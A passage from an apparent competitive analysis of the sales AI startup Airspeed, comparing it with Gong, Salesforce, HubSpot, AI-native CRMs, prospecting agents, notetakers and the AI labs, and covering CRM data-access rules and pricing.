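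The merged company can connect a forecast to the emails that might change it. When a deal starts to slip, its software can alert the manager and contact the buyer. Salesloft also promised to double research spending. But the company has to combine two sets of products that overlap because Clari had already bought Groove, a direct rival of Salesloft. It also has to reassure customers after the Drift theft.

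Outreach, Salesloft's old competitor, has a similar advantage with teams that already run their sequences in it, because they can add its call analysis without approving another supplier. It offers less to a team like Priya's, whose main problem is keeping track of long deals rather than contacting many strangers.

Airspeed also relies on Gong, Outreach and Salesloft for the recordings that some customers import, and any of the three could make importing harder.

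### Salesforce and HubSpot

Companies that own CRM platforms already have the customer's records and permissions, and a contract that the customer's purchasing department has approved. Salesforce also has far greater resources than Airspeed. Its revenue in the quarter to October was $11.63 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*), which equals the amount of Airspeed's Series A about every four hours.

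Salesforce (2026) reported in August that ARR for Agentforce had passed $1.5 billion, up more than 240% in a year. Some of that growth may come from a wider definition. That quarter, Salesforce began including Slackbot, the assistant in its messaging service Slack, and Headless 360, which opens Salesforce to outside software. Its count of work done by AI has changed too. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reported 7.2 billion tasks in the latest quarter, against a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. Like Airspeed's count of agent runs, this count measures activity, and many of the tasks are unrelated to sales.

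Info-Tech Research Group's *Gong, Agentforce Sales, and Avoma Named 2026 Conversation Intelligence Champions* (2026) is a better sign of the threat to Airspeed. Its top group for call-analysis software contains Salesforce's own sales product, along with Gong and Avoma, which began as a notetaker, so a Salesforce customer can get well-regarded call analysis without leaving Salesforce.

Salesforce's agents are less useful to companies that keep their information elsewhere. Priya's company uses HubSpot, so switching to Agentforce would mean replacing its CRM. Salesforce's prices are also hard to follow. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) warns that Salesforce's growing number of pricing models could cause friction with customers that use AI from several suppliers.

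HubSpot may be the more direct threat, because it sells mainly to small and mid-sized businesses and Airspeed's typical customer is mid-sized. It had nearly 279,000 customers in September 2025, and Sacra reports that its sales product now includes guidance on which deals to pursue and agents that look for prospects. The average HubSpot customer paid about $11,500 in 2025, less than the $15,000 a year that Airspeed may charge for 20 reps, though that average includes many tiny firms. Priya's managers would have to decide whether better records of their calls are worth about as much as the CRM itself.

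### New CRMs built around AI

Some startups want to replace the CRM. Dreamteam raised $53 million in a combined seed and Series A round led by Accel, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Goodbye, manual work*. Anand Venkatraman, its chief executive, argues that older CRMs were built around fixed fields and manual entry, so they miss details such as a buyer's hesitation over price. Dreamteam instead maintains a "company brain" that updates itself from meetings, emails and other tools. Of its four agents, Rachel researches accounts, Sally prepares for meetings and follows up, Raj watches for deals at risk, and Alex administers the CRM.

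This design could avoid several of the problems in Priya's deal. Airspeed had the right budget for Harrow on its own page while HubSpot still had the old one. A company that runs both the call analysis and the CRM needs only one budget figure, and it doesn't have to ask a competitor for access to the data. Dreamteam could still attach a call to the wrong deal or misunderstand what Marta said, because those errors don't depend on who owns the database.

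Dreamteam is much harder to adopt than Airspeed because customers have to move off their existing CRM, while Airspeed leaves it in place. A company that has used Salesforce for ten years has reports, billing connections and habits that depend on it. New companies have less to move, which helps explain the success of Attio, a London company whose flexible CRM is popular with startups.

### Software that contacts new prospects

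11x, Artisan and Unify sell software that works before there is a deal, finding potential buyers, researching them and writing to them. 11x's agent is called Alice, and Artisan's is called Ava. Unify starts a sequence of messages when it detects a sign of interest, such as a visit to the seller's website. These products contact people outside the customer's company, which Airspeed's published guides don't show its agents doing. Customers can also count the resulting replies and meetings.

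They know much less about what happens after the first meeting. An agent that wrote the first email to Marta would have no record of the CFO's new role unless another product supplied it. The companies also depend on emails that recipients dislike and that Germany usually forbids without consent.

The table shows one announced funding round for each startup. The rounds are from different years, so they are only a rough guide to each company's resources.

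| Company | Starting point | Round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamteam | New CRM | $53 million | November 2026 |
| Attio | New CRM | $52 million | August 2025 |
| 11x | Contacting prospects | $50 million | 2024 |
| Unify | Contacting prospects | $40 million | July 2025 |
| Artisan | Contacting prospects | $25 million | April 2025 |
| Airspeed | Analyzing calls | $20 million | June 2026 |

The history of 11x is a reason to check growth figures in this market. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that the company had displayed the logos of businesses that weren't its customers. One of them, the sales data company ZoomInfo, said it had only run a short trial, in which the product did significantly worse than ZoomInfo's own staff. Former employees described heavy cancellations, which 11x disputed. They also said 11x counted a full year's revenue from contracts that customers could leave after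 about three months. Andreessen Horowitz, which had led the $50 million round, denied a rumor that it might sue.

How a startup counts its revenue matters more than which customers it can name. If ten customers each sign a $60,000 annual contract that they can cancel after three months, the seller can report annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $600,000 on the first day. If seven cancel, the true figure is $180,000, but the company may already have raised money on the larger one. Nobody has accused Airspeed of anything similar, but its count of 200 customers would be more informative if it left out those who could still cancel early.

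### Notetakers and rivals of Airspeed's size

Fathom, Fireflies, Grain and Avoma began by recording and summarizing meetings, then added CRM updates and coaching. Fathom has a free version. An employee can start using one of these tools without a sales demonstration or a setup project, which is a big advantage over Airspeed. The companies that make them can also become large businesses. Investors valued Fireflies at more than $1 billion in June 2025.

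A cheap notetaker would probably give Priya a good summary of her June call, but it would do less to help her managers enforce their own definition of a champion across every deal or set different overwriting rules for each CRM field. Airspeed has to persuade customers to pay for these extra features, because they can get a transcript and a summary almost anywhere.

Some smaller startups sell nearly the same thing as Airspeed. Sacra considers Attention the closest because it also updates the CRM, drafts follow-ups and coaches reps. Momentum can work on top of Gong, so customers don't have to replace their recorder. WINN.AI guides the rep during the call. On 9 June, a tool like this could have reminded Priya to ask Marta how much the late payments were costing Harrow, a figure that later analysis of the recording couldn't supply.

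### Who controls access to the data

Airspeed needs to read and update deals in CRMs, and each CRM's owner decides how outside software may do this. Salesforce and its subsidiary Slack have both tightened their rules since 2025.

Slack changed its terms in May 2025 to stop outside apps from copying messages in bulk or using data from its programming interface to train language models. It also sharply limited how fast commercial apps outside its official marketplace could read messages. The changes hurt companies such as Glean, whose search product had relied on an index of customers' messages. Slack later offered a search interface that lets approved apps look up messages as needed.

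Airspeed can still post a handoff note in Slack under these rules, but they would limit its ability to build a lasting memory from what reps write there. Suppose Priya and her manager agree in Slack on the lowest price they will accept from Harrow. An agent could look up that message through the approved search, but Airspeed couldn't simply copy the whole channel into its own store.

In September 2025, after a series of data thefts, Salesforce stopped most users from connecting apps that an administrator hadn't installed. This was a reasonable security measure, but it makes it harder for one rep to try a product and then persuade the rest of the team. A customer that buys Airspeed officially would involve an administrator anyway.

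The changes in 2026 are more about money. Headless 360 lets outside agents use Salesforce without going through its user interface, partly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and use another program's data and functions. The agents must follow the user's existing permissions and the company's rules for valid data, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Expands Headless 360 to Enable Agentic CX*. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief revenue officer, told analysts that Salesforce would look for fair ways "to monetize those new interactions", in remarks that longform.social republished.

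Salesforce includes basic MCP access in its Enterprise Edition and above, according to Redress Compliance, a software contract consultancy. But some actions and data queries already use Flex Credits, which customers buy from Salesforce, and the account behind each request needs a Salesforce license. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists additional types of usage that apply only to Headless 360. Redress Compliance found that Salesforce had not yet announced how many credits some of them would use.

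In October, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, a step toward charging for their use. By early December, Salesforce's pricing separated agents that serve business teams from more autonomous ones that serve a whole company. The more autonomous agents use up Flex Credits when they work through Salesforce's MCP server, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026).

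Airspeed's Salesforce connection is older than these rules and presumably uses the ordinary programming interface, so the new charges may not affect it yet. But they could be expensive if Salesforce extended them. Suppose an agent runs 430 times a month, as in the example of 20 reps, and looks up ten records each time. At 10 cents a lookup, the price of a standard Agentforce action in 2025, access would cost $430 a month, compared with $26 for the model if the agent read extracted facts. The yearly access charge would be about a third of a $15,000 contract, whether Airspeed or its customer paid it.

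Airspeed could avoid most of that charge by having its agents read copied CRM values, as they already do with tracked fields, but the copies can be out of date. A charge for each lookup would therefore give Airspeed a financial reason to keep the weakness that Salesforce criticizes in outside products.

### Laboratories that supply models and sell agents

Airspeed can switch models, which gives it some protection if one AI lab raises its prices, but not if all the labs sell agents that do the same work as Airspeed's.

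OpenAI's *Practice better CRM hygiene with Codex* (June 2026) explains how to build something like Airspeed's write-back. The user fills in a template with the team's CRM, the fields to update, the approved sources and the fields that need special permission. Codex then helps build a workflow that reads a transcript or email thread and proposes changes. For each change, a reviewer sees the current value, the new value, the evidence and any doubts. By default, the workflow doesn't update the CRM automatically, and the guide recommends adding automatic updates only after the people responsible for the CRM, security and privacy have approved them.

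In Priya's deal, the workflow should propose changing the budget from $50,000 to $38,000 and quote Marta. It would need Priya's approval, because amounts count as sensitive in the template. Airspeed's default settings left the old figure in place. Reviewers following the guide would also stop if the conversation could refer to more than one record, which might have caught Marta's remark about Canada.

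But the guide also shows how much work a specialist saves. The people to consult include account owners, sales managers, the CRM administrator, IT, security and sometimes lawyers. Somebody has to design the field map, test it on sample records and correct the instructions when reviewers keep rejecting the same kind of change. Airspeed's analysts do much of this for their customers. A company with a capable sales operations team might prefer to do the work itself, particularly if it already pays for ChatGPT.

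OpenAI also sells workspace agents, which a company can build and share in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* explains how another program can start one by sending it a message. When Priya marked the Harrow deal as won, her company's software could tell an agent to write the handoff note. The software could use the same conversation for every event in that deal, so the agent could refer to its earlier work.

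A program that starts an agent through OpenAI's interface gets a link to the ChatGPT conversation and can check whether the run has finished, but it can't collect the agent's answer through that interface. Airspeed's interface does let other programs collect finished results, a small advantage that OpenAI could probably remove with one update.

The laboratories have also partnered with Salesforce. In August, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which began with a plugin containing 37 prebuilt sales skills. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* that sellers can prepare for meetings, review deals and update live CRM records without opening Salesforce. Claudeforce was first available to a few customers, with an open beta planned for September.

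On 2 December Salesforce (2026) announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, called ChatGPTforce. A rep can update a deal by talking to ChatGPT, which can also draft follow-ups and revise quotes. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that keep working between conversations, can watch an account for problems and update the rep's notes before a meeting. They ask the rep when something needs a decision or approval.

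This is very close to Airspeed's "system of action", and it combines two of the companies Airspeed depends on. The announcement is only days old, so there is little evidence of how well the product works. The consulting firm West Monroe credits it with saving 13,000 hours a year on weekly reports, but that is a customer's statement in a press release. The product also isn't much use to Priya, whose company uses HubSpot. But HubSpot customers have been able to connect their CRM to ChatGPT since June 2025, so the laboratories can still reach her.

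### Will a specialist survive?

Gong is the best evidence that a sales software company can grow even when customers can build their own tools with general AI models. They already could in early 2026, when Gong's growth was speeding up. Anthropic, which makes some of the best of those models, is a Gong customer, and Gong says its software saves Anthropic's sellers ten hours a week. Anthropic could have built its own call-analysis agent but apparently had more valuable work for its engineers, and most companies have even less reason to build one.

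A specialist can also work across products whose owners compete. Priya's company has facts about Harrow in HubSpot, Zoom, email, Slack and possibly Pylon. HubSpot has little reason to make its agents work equally well with Salesforce, while Airspeed already supports both. Customers may value that independence more if Salesforce makes outside agents costly, because they won't want to depend on Salesforce for everything.

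But Airspeed can't easily repeat Gong's success. Gong has 25 times as many customers and spent ten years collecting conversations before general models became this capable. OpenAI's own sales team uses Salesforce through ChatGPT, so at least one company manages with the general product. The features that first draw customers to Airspeed (transcripts, summaries and CRM updates) are also the easiest to copy. If companies get those free with products they already have, Airspeed will have to win customers with its agents and setup work alone, which take longer to demonstrate and cost more to deliver.

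Salesforce's own agents seem more likely to replace Airspeed at companies that keep nearly everything in Salesforce and have simple needs. If those agents are good enough, the customer avoids another contract, security review and set of access rights. Airspeed has a better chance with companies that use many systems and have complicated sales, provided they are large enough to pay for the setup. There may be plenty of these companies, but they are also the customers Gong wants most.

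A larger company could also absorb Airspeed by buying it. Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion takeover of the customer service company Fin in the latest quarter and announced deals to buy Braze, a marketing company, for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, another customer service company, for $2.7 billion. If a buyer paid $280 million for Airspeed, about four times its estimated valuation, the Series A investors would roughly quadruple their money. Customers might be less pleased, especially if the new owner sold one CRM and lost interest in supporting the other. Before signing, Priya's company should therefore make sure it can export its recordings, extracted facts and agent prompts in a form another product can use.
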